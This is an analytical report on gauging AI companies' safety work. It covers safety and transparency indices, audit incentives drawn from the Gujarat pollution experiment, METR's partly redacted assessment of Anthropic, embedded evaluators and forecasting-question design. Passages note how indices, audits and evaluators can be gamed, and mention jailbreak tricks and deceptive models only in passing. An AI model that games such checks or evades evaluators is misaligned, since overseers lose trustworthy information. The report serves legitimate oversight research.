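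The objection partly holds for some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once the model is on other people's computers. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral received an F in five domains. Even if it had received a C for current harms, the domain that includes the safeguards indicator, its total would have been between about 0.55 and 0.66, which is still an F.

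The institute intends the index to be a target. Its two-page summary describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure", and its website lists ways for companies to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice is demanding, such as ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to override its safety advisers. But publishing a document is easier than changing what a company does, and the institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims. An increase in the number of companies with published frameworks would therefore be weak evidence of safer development.

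### Three rounds of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A transparency index should be harder to game in one respect, since a company that publishes more information to raise its score is doing what the index is meant to encourage. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mostly from Stanford, has 100 yes-or-no indicators of what companies disclose about their models, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the scores before discussing the rest. Companies can see and dispute their scores before publication.

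*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to show whether companies become more or less transparent over time, but also planned to adjust its indicators as the field changed. The next two rounds showed that these aims conflict.

| Round | Companies | Average score | Highest score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote their own reports |
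| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Most indicators, some companies, fewer company reports |

The indicators stayed the same in 2024, so changed criteria cannot explain that year's rise. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of it to the new reports, in which companies disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. That was a real gain in transparency, though the research team might have missed some older disclosures in 2023, when it did all the searching itself.

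For 2025 the team replaced 55 indicators, modified 36 and kept nine. It made several stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. The average fell by 17 points, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress "has deteriorated". They acknowledge that different indicators, companies and reporting methods may all have contributed to the fall, but do not estimate each one's share.

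Wan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for the other two causes. The four companies new in 2025 averaged about 22 points, compared with 49 for the nine that returned. The eight returning companies whose exact change they give fell by about 6 points on average. So roughly two-thirds of the headline fall came from scoring a different set of companies.

Two of those eight, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the average falls by less than one point, because gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer almost cancel the losses at Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The large drop in the average is therefore poor evidence that the typical company became more secretive.

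The effect of the new criteria is still unknown. They could account for the whole fall in returning companies' scores, or they could hide an improvement that the old indicators would have shown. Scoring these companies on both sets of indicators for one year would have measured the effect, but would have required them to fill in a second report.

Some companies did become less open on comparable questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. These examples are more convincing than the average because a reader can directly compare each company's answers.

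The index also partly measures how much work companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those for which the index team searched for the information, although less open companies were probably also less likely to take part. After seeing their first scores in 2025, companies clarified or added to their disclosures, and the average rose by almost ten points. If a contract with a supplier forbids a company to reveal a figure, the company generally gets the point for explaining the contract, so it could agree to more secrecy in its contracts and keep its score.

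Equal weights also let companies raise their scores through easy disclosures. A company earns one point for publishing terms of use and one point for disclosing how far a model's training data overlaps with its tests. All 13 companies published terms of use, but none disclosed the overlap, even though that information would help outsiders judge whether benchmark scores are inflated.

### Pairing refusals with harmless requests

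A newer index scores models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an article by a firm that compares AI models, launched the Artificial Analysis Safety Index in December 2026. The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same type of harm. The firm adapted four of the five tests from public ones and wrote the fifth to check whether common tricks for getting around refusals work.

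The index is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first. The kind of mean affects how well a model can score by refusing everything. Suppose the refusal rate has a weight of 0.7. With an arithmetic mean, a model that refuses every request scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. It narrowly beats a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, which scores 0.69. With a weighted geometric mean, the first model scores zero and the second 0.68. Under either rule, publishing both rates next to the index would show that the first model answers no harmless requests.

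Developers can still train on paired test questions, since a model can learn which member of each pair to refuse. Four public tests share this weakness. The firm's own test adds protection only if developers cannot see its questions. Pairs also become less useful as models improve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a test that matches harmless prompts with similar-sounding dangerous ones, and marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones.

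Artificial Analysis runs open models without safety filters but tests closed ones through their developers' own services, to simulate what a determined user would face. The developer of a closed model can therefore raise its score by putting a better filter in front of an unchanged model. A better filter helps prevent misuse of the service, but it does not make the model itself better aligned.

An index's rankings also depend on which harms it covers. The firm developed a list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, supported by 24 other organisations. The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that partners identified as their greatest concerns. Starting with uncontroversial harms makes the scores easier to defend. But the index leaves deception, sycophancy, bias and most privacy risks for later, so for now a model that deceives its users could rank first.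 Several partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and AI21 Labs, also develop models, so companies that the index may score helped to decide what it should cover.

### False data in Doing Business and university rankings

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. It scored each economy on ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes, and averaged the scores with equal weight. Governments took the ranking seriously, and India's government set a goal of reaching the top 50.

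The Bank stopped publishing the index in September 2021, after internal reviews found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported that China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition. Staff raised it to 78th by changing some of the inputs, under pressure from senior managers, who were seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the managers named, denied wrongdoing.

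Having ten topics gave little protection against manipulation because the same staff controlled all of them and answered to the same managers. It may even have made manipulation easier, since a few small changes in separate topics attract less attention than one big change. The publisher of an index of AI companies would face similar pressure if it depended on those companies for money or access.

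*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American universities by combining many measures into one index, and it has relied heavily on data from the universities themselves, some of it false. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, checked the figures behind Columbia's second-place rank against other records. Columbia had reported that about 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but he estimated that the share was between 63% and 67%. The university later admitted errors and put the share at 57%, and its rank fell to 18th.

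Temple University's case was plainly fraud. Its online business degree came first in the magazine's ranking four years in a row, helped by false data, including on how many students had taken an entrance exam. A jury convicted the business school's former dean in 2021.

Changing the averaging rule would not have solved either problem. A university that can invent one figure can invent the lowest one, which counts most under a geometric mean or a minimum. Columbia was exposed because somebody could compare one part of the index with an independent record, the university's own class listings. An index of AI companies needs some parts that can be checked in this way and whose data the companies do not supply.

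### Publishing the parts without a total

One response is to publish the component scores without a total. Companies then have no single number to target, and a funder who cares only about alignment can see the existential safety score without privacy averaged into it. Replacing one indicator also no longer breaks the whole series. The World Bank chose this approach for its successor to Doing Business, which gives separate scores for its main areas but no overall ranking.

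Leaving out the total has drawbacks. Companies can advertise whichever part flatters them. If nine equally good companies were ranked at random in six domains, each would have about a 51% chance of coming first in at least one. Journalists can also calculate an average themselves, probably with equal weights and no warning about the margin of error. A total also draws attention to the details. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's grades and rankings, but led with its finding that companies had weakened their commitments.

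Companies can often be ranked from their domain grades without choosing any weights. In the institute's index, OpenAI's letter grade is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in every domain, and DeepMind's is better than Meta's in every domain, so no choice of domain weights would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. Meta and Z.ai cannot be ranked this way, because Z.ai did better on current harms and Meta did better on most of the rest. A publisher could report OpenAI's lead over Meta as a finding and say that the order of Meta and Z.ai depends on what the reader values.

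If a grant programme or a procurement rule needs one grade, the publisher can limit how far strong domains make up for weak ones. For example, it could cap a company's total at one point above its weakest domain. Using the published letter grades for the weakest domain, this would cut Meta's score from 1.32 to 1.00 and Anthropic's from 2.66 to 2.30, almost level with OpenAI's 2.28. Anthropic could then regain its lead only by improving on existential safety. The cap would still depend on the reviewers' judgement of that domain and on whether the companies had told them the truth.

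## Having outsiders check the numbers

No averaging rule can correct a false figure. Columbia's false class sizes came to light because a mathematician could compare them with the university's own listings. Few indicators of alignment research can be compared with a public record, so someone usually has to go into the company to check them. Independent verification means having an indicator checked by someone whom the measured party doesn't control and can't easily replace. Most of the checks that AI companies now offer don't fully meet this definition.

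### Four kinds of check

Anthropic's statement that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety in one week of July 2026 could be checked in four ways.

| Check | Question | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Do the project totals give 6%? | The usage table behind the figure |
| Classification | Were the projects in the safety column about safety? | Project descriptions, code, and staff who can explain them |
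| Completeness | Does the table include all R&D compute? | Purchase records, cloud contracts, and freedom to look beyond the files the company hands over |
| Interpretation | Does the figure support the conclusion the company draws from it? | Specialists, earlier figures and the research results |

Suppose the table lists 100 units of compute, six of them for safety. An auditor who checks only the sum will confirm the 6%. If two of those six units went to product work, the true share is 4%. If the company also left 20 rented units out of the table, the share is 3.3%. The auditor's certificate would still be accurate, because it covered only the arithmetic.

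A figure can also pass the first three checks and fail the last. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. These objections would apply even if every response had been counted correctly. The report also drew on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

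### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives was done with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, most of them textile plants. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

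The audit rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. Yet everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $200–300). Doing the work properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

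The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically within a couple of weeks.
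- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated the readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The comparison showed that 29% of the old-style audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much like the English ambulance times at eight minutes.

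Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21, closing at least half of that gap. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants faced the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

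Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor only with itself and still found more honest reporting under the new rules, so the result does not depend on the new system having attracted better auditors.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay added to the effect in the second year. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little to deter an auditor who expects more business from lenient reports, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. The reform also left gaps. Each year, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit under either system, and auditors still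 arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run cleaner on the day.

### What carries over to AI companies

Paying auditors from a central pool is the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund, and a board they do not control could choose and pay the auditors. Donors can play the same role, though a donor may have views about which company deserves a good report.

Random assignment is harder because it needs a supply of auditors. Gujarat had 34 to 42 participating audit firms, depending on the year. Very few organisations can judge a frontier company's research, and some of their staff have worked at such companies. With only two or three qualified evaluators, random assignment would still stop a company from choosing the most lenient one, but there would be too few to rank by accuracy and pay according to which quarter of the ranking they fell in.

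Repeat checks are in one way easier for AI than for pollution. Pollution changes from week to week, so the colleges had to return quickly. If an AI company has kept its records, a second team can examine the same compute logs or rerun the same benchmark months later. The second team could also recheck a random sample of the projects that the first approved as safety research, much as Dean and Larsen would sample projects for their compute reports.

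Safety research is harder to check than sulphur dioxide levels. Chemists agree on what sulphur dioxide is, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a project counts as safety research, as ETO's own labellers did about a quarter of the time. Paying evaluators to match each other would push them towards the conventional answer and penalise anyone who spotted something new. Repeat checks should therefore concentrate on clear cases and on facts, such as which model a team trained and who used the result.

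Plants in Gujarat cut their emissions because the regulator could act on a bad report. No comparable authority acts when an AI company spends a low share of its compute on safety, so more honest reporting might not change the research. AI companies also have reason to hide how they train their models from competitors, while the plants had little reason to hide their pollution readings. The most ambitious outside assessment of AI companies so far encountered this secrecy.

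### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether some bottleneck would stop it.

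The evidence METR reviewed included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews, according to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items that it judged too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

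Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. They found no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress within a year, but their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detail.

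The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Staff at Anthropic also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and rightly, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait days for a training run to finish.

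A companion review by METR shows most clearly what access can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was arithmetically defensible but misleading. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed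 the company's early warning threshold.

### A conclusion without its evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information before publication, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

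Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. The second reason is serious, but a company could use it to hide almost anything about its research, and readers cannot judge whether it justifies each redaction.

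Readers can still learn something from an evaluator's conclusion when they cannot see the evidence for it. How much they learn depends on how often the evaluator would reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks a company's claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the evaluator endorses 90% of true claims. If the evaluator also endorses 30% of false claims, its endorsement raises that probability to 75%. If it endorses 70% of false claims, the probability rises only to 56%.

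METR's record is some evidence of its independence, since it rejected the reasoning of the February report and criticised the public wording in August. But a single unflattering finding is weaker evidence than it looks. When METR published its assessment in November, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may well have liked to hear that the company's research was speeding up.

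The withheld evidence also did little to narrow the estimate. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is about as wide as the range from the public benchmark scores alone, although the two are not strictly comparable because the first is a judgement and the second comes from varying the analysis. Readers who distrust METR can still conclude from the public scores that there was probably some acceleration, but they have little except METR's judgement to tell them how much of it came from AI. METR says that readers have to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

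There are remedies other than publication. In Gujarat, the second measurement mattered even though the public never saw it. A second evaluator could read the full report and the evidence under the same confidentiality terms, then publish only whether it agreed and where it disagreed. A government could do the same, and Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

A safety figure would raise mostly the same questions as the capabilities claim discussed above. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and others track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Capabilities have benchmarks with gradable answers, but no similar index of alignment progress exists. An evaluator would therefore have to rely more on interviews and judgement, which are the hardest kinds of evidence for readers to check.

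McCandlish's argument for secrecy should be weaker for safety work, because everyone benefits if a rival copies a good method for detecting deception. But calculating the share of compute used for safety also requires a figure for total compute, and Anthropic lists compute among the information it considers commercially sensitive. A company could therefore publish a share of 6%, have an evaluator confirm it, and redact the figures for both safety compute and total compute.

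### Who chooses and pays the next checkers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

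These terms are better than those of the November assessment, which McCandlish described as a separate project and in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. They do not cover every evaluator, because Anthropic is setting up three tiers and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report.

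Anthropic picks the evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and computing tokens from the companies. It used free tokens in the November assessment, mostly to analyse data. METR therefore has no fee to lose, as a Gujarat auditor did, but an evaluator that specialises in frontier companies still has an incentive to stay on good terms with them because it needs continued access.

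Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether companies keep to their safety practices and commitments, to report incidents and to help assess how well models are aligned. That list does not include research indicators, but an indicator would come within scope if a company turned it into a commitment, for example by promising to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety. METR could probably check how the company classified that compute, since it can talk to the researchers. The ban on customer data need not prevent it from checking the total compute pool, because it can count the chips that serve customers without reading what the customers wrote.

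UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach. Like Anthropic, OpenAI would choose its own evaluators. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR responded with a public list of conditions, including private interviews with staff and timely publication.

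The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies but commits them to less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and Anthropic describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and appears to let each company choose its own auditor. A pledge this general doesn't settle who would pay the auditors or whether they would check research figures.

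Legislation could change who chooses the auditor. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. If there were several such bodies, a developer could choose the most lenient and would presumably pay it too, as the Gujarat plants did. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment makes it easier to exclude a bad auditor, but Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate that they could lose. Both bills were written for AI systems, not for counts or shares of research.

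Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Gujarat also had compulsory annual audits, so the requirement alone is little reassurance. Its value will depend on whether the company hires its own auditor and on what standard the auditor applies. If the standard is the company's own published safety framework, the audit will cover a research indicator only if the company included it in the framework. This makes Dean and Larsen's idea of putting compute shares in such frameworks more attractive to regulators, but it also gives companies a reason to leave them out.

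### People inside the company

Employees often know things that no outside auditor would think to ask about, such as when a product team got a safety title and whether anyone's work changed afterwards. OpenAI never published how much compute its Superalignment team received, so what the public knows about it came largely from people familiar with the team.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay explaining his resignation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, Robinson argued that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. He wanted frontier companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one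 person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this critique "substantial and correct".

Robinson, who was responsible for OpenAI's published reports, thought the company was not being nearly careful enough. He did not claim that the reports contained false figures, but a reader who graded OpenAI on their existence and quality would have had trouble discovering his concern. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its procedure much more easily than whether staff would have felt free to stop a launch when the procedure had missed something. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that no reasonable set of rules can withstand people determined to game them.

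Culture cannot replace the rules either, since outsiders can't measure it and every company will say it has a good one. Insiders can testify, but they see only part of the company, may own shares in it or bear a grudge against it, and tend to speak most freely after they leave. Staff who quit in protest are also a poor sample of everyone who worked there.

Private interviews let evaluators learn what employees know without waiting for them to resign. An evaluator checking a safety headcount could draw 30 names at random from the company's list and ask each person what they did last month and what they did before their title changed. For this to work, the evaluator must choose the names, the company must not learn who said what, and staff must face no penalty for answering. METR's demand for private interviews was about risk assessments, but it is also important for checking research indicators.

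### Whether an audit is just another label to buy

A company that can relabel its research can also shop for an auditor who will approve the new labels. In Gujarat, some auditors sold reports for less than it would have cost to measure anything.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to METR's role as an embedded evaluator, arguing that it is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. He thinks that presenting such an arrangement as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

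He is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. His charge about independence is harder to reconcile with what METR published two months later, which contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's own report. Social ties could still soften a judgement without anyone noticing, including METR. METR's work was informative, but its arrangement with Anthropic is a poor model to rely on because future evaluators may be less scrupulous and companies less patient.

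The danger grows if an index awards points for having an audit. A company then earns as much credit for a superficial audit as for a thorough one, and "independently verified" can come to mean only that someone checked the arithmetic. A publisher can avoid this by giving no credit for the audit itself and reporting which of the four checks the auditor carried out. A safety compute share might appear as "6%, arithmetic and classification checked, completeness not checked". The publisher should also state who chose the auditor, who paid them, and who could have ended the work early.

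An auditor's past disagreements with clients also help readers judge its work, if it publishes them. An auditor that demanded corrections to six of 40 claims has shown that it can withhold approval. If it had approved all 40, its clients might all have been honest, but a reader would want a second auditor to repeat a few of the checks. Auditors may start objecting to trivial points to look tough, so the corrections need to be large enough to have changed what a reader would conclude.

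## Writing forecasting questions on an indicator, and retiring it

A funder planning a five-year programme wants forecasts of an indicator as well as audits of its existing figures. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect many people's estimates of a future number or event and score them against what happens. Their questions must be resolvable, meaning that a rule written in advance settles the answer on a set date. The rule usually refers to an indicator, because a question like "Will alignment research make good progress by 2028?" is too vague for any rule to settle.

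Forecasters predict the indicator's value, including any effect of gaming. Suppose safety's share of conference papers is 8.3%, and a forecaster expects real growth to take it to 9% by 2028. She also sees a 60% chance that a large funder will start to reward safety papers, which would lead authors to relabel enough work to add 3 percentage points. Her expected value is 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 10.8%. Leaving out the gaming would make her forecast worse. But a newspaper that reported "safety research to grow by 30%" would present the whole 2.5-point rise as progress, when she expects only 0.7 points of it to be real.

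A forecast may also miss gaming that some forecasters know about. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that common scoring rules discourage people from sharing information. For example, someone who learns that a laboratory is about to rename three teams has an advantage only while the other forecasters don't know.

### Questions already on the platforms

In Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020), forecasters estimated the number of such papers on arXiv from 2021 through 2026. Three shorter versions have resolved. In Metaculus' six-month version, the combined forecast was 287 papers and the result was 260. In Metaculus' one-year version (2021), the forecast was 583 and the result was 560, and in Metaculus' two-year version (2021), the forecast was 1,464 and the result was 1,211. The forecasts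 were fairly close but too high each time. Because the periods overlap, this is closer to one test than to three.

The forecasters' last estimate for the full six years was 7,121. If about 1,200 papers appeared in the first two years, the other four would average nearly 1,500 each, about two and a half times the earlier rate. The estimate reflects how many papers are published and how they are labelled. Because the question's title includes explainability, a paper on explaining credit decisions counts as much as one on deceptive models. The question closed to new forecasts in February 2025, eight months before arXiv stopped taking unreviewed computer science surveys, so forecasters could not adjust for the change. Metaculus' ten-year version (2021), with an estimate of 14,500, closed in April 2025, so its forecasters cannot adjust either, although it runs until 2031.

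Questions about companies depend even more on definitions. One example is Metaculus' *Will all frontier labs dedicate at least 10% of compute to alignment/safety*, which concerns 2029. The company in Dean and Larsen's example, whose safety share could be anything from 4% to 11.1%, would pass or fail depending only on the definitions used. A company at 9% would also know exactly how much work it needs to relabel to reach the threshold, as companies did under the Chinese tax thresholds. Because the question covers "all" laboratories, one company that publishes nothing could make it impossible to settle.

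Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* covers 2026, 2030 and 2036. A company can easily prevent a "yes" by giving two people the right title, so a "no" would be weak evidence of safety work. A "yes" is more informative because few companies would want one. However, a company that moved its safety researchers into product teams might produce a "yes" without cutting any research. Metaculus lists the 2026 part as resolved "yes" and gives a 28% chance of "yes" for 2030.

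Token efforts, perhaps one small joint project per company, could also satisfy the Metaculus question *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*, which forecasters gave an 11% chance for the start of 2030. Metaculus user sandman (2025) wrote a question on whether a company will release a frontier model in 2029 without third-party evaluations, and forecasters put the chance at 75%. A superficial evaluation could make this question resolve "no" unless the criteria specify what the evaluator must see.

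Judges can settle questions that public records can't. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) relies for many of its questions on a "resolution council", a group willing to reach a subjective judgement. *Long list of AI questions* would use the council's best estimate even to settle how much the world spends on training AI up to 2040. A council can refuse to count relabelled work, but forecasters then have to predict its opinions, and companies can lobby it.

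The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts about AI, asks them to predict what percentage of the panel will vote for each of several scenarios in December 2030. A similar vote on alignment would avoid depending on one indicator, but its results are easy to misread. Someone who answers "30%" for the slow scenario is predicting its share of the vote, not giving slow progress a 30% chance, and could be 99% sure of that prediction or only 51% sure.

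### One question from start to finish

Suppose a publisher wants forecasts of what share of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2028 will be about safety. The conference tracker already measures this share, but a forecasting question needs more rules than a tracker.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Safety papers as a percentage of all papers in the three main tracks, pooled |
| Corpus | Titles and abstracts of the final versions, as downloaded on 31 January 2029 |
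| Classifier | A saved copy of one language model, with the prompt and settings published at the opening |
| Cut-off | Papers in the safety class that score at least 5 out of 7 for how central safety is |
| Human check | A random 300 of the papers the classifier counts and 600 of those it does not |
| Disagreement | If the classifier's share is outside the check's margin of error, the check's estimate is the answer |
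| Missing data | If one conference publishes no list by 31 March 2029, use the other two; if two publish none, annul the question |
| Objections | Anyone has 30 days to object before the answer becomes final |

The corpus rule has to specify which version of each paper to use. The tracker's makers could not retrieve 45 ICML papers from 2026 because their titles had changed significantly between the first and final versions. Readers see the final version, but authors can add safety language to it after peer review.

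The publisher keeps a copy of the classifier because a company can withdraw or alter a model it hosts, and a newer model might classify more papers as safety even if authors wrote as before. Before the question opens, the publisher runs the classifier on the 2025 and 2026 papers with the same cut-off. Forecasters would otherwise start from the tracker's 8.3%, which would be too high a baseline because it covers the whole safety class.

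Hiding the prompt, as benchmarks do with held-out items, would make it harder for authors to tailor their writing to it, but forecasters would not know exactly what they were forecasting. It is better here to publish the prompt and keep the sample unpredictable, for example by drawing it with numbers from a public lottery held after the download.

For the check, two judges read the title and abstract of each sampled paper and apply the same definition and cut-off, and a third judge settles disagreements. The judges don't see the classifier's labels or the authors' names. The publisher mixes in some papers from 2026, without telling the judges which, to find out whether they are stricter than the judges who checked the earlier papers.

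In an invented example, the conferences accept 25,000 papers and the classifier counts 2,500 of them, or 10%, as safety papers. The judges confirm 240 of the 300 counted papers they check, which contributes 8 percentage points. They also find 6 safety papers among the 600 they check from those the classifier rejected, which adds 0.9 points because the classifier rejected 90% of all the papers. The check's estimate is 8.9%, with a margin of error of about 0.85 points. The classifier's 10% is outside that range, so the question resolves at 8.9%.

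Most of the margin of error comes from the rejected papers, since each safety paper found there represents 37 or 38 others. Doubling that sample to 1,200 would cut the margin to about 0.7 points, while doubling the sample of counted papers would barely reduce it.

Losing one conference should matter little, since the tracker found similar safety shares at all three. Other changes are harder to foresee. For example, if NeurIPS created a separate track for safety papers, a literal reading of "main tracks" would exclude them and the share would fall sharply. The question should therefore name two people to decide how the rules apply to unforeseen changes, and neither should be allowed to forecast.

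### A second question on a measure that is harder to game

The human check corrects the classifier's mistakes, but it does not catch authors who exaggerate, because the judges read the same abstracts as the classifier. A second question can cover exaggeration by having specialists read only the methods and results of the sampled papers that the judges confirmed, then decide whether the work addresses a safety problem. Its answer is the first question's answer multiplied by the proportion of those papers that pass. To raise it, authors would have to change their experiments, not just their wording.

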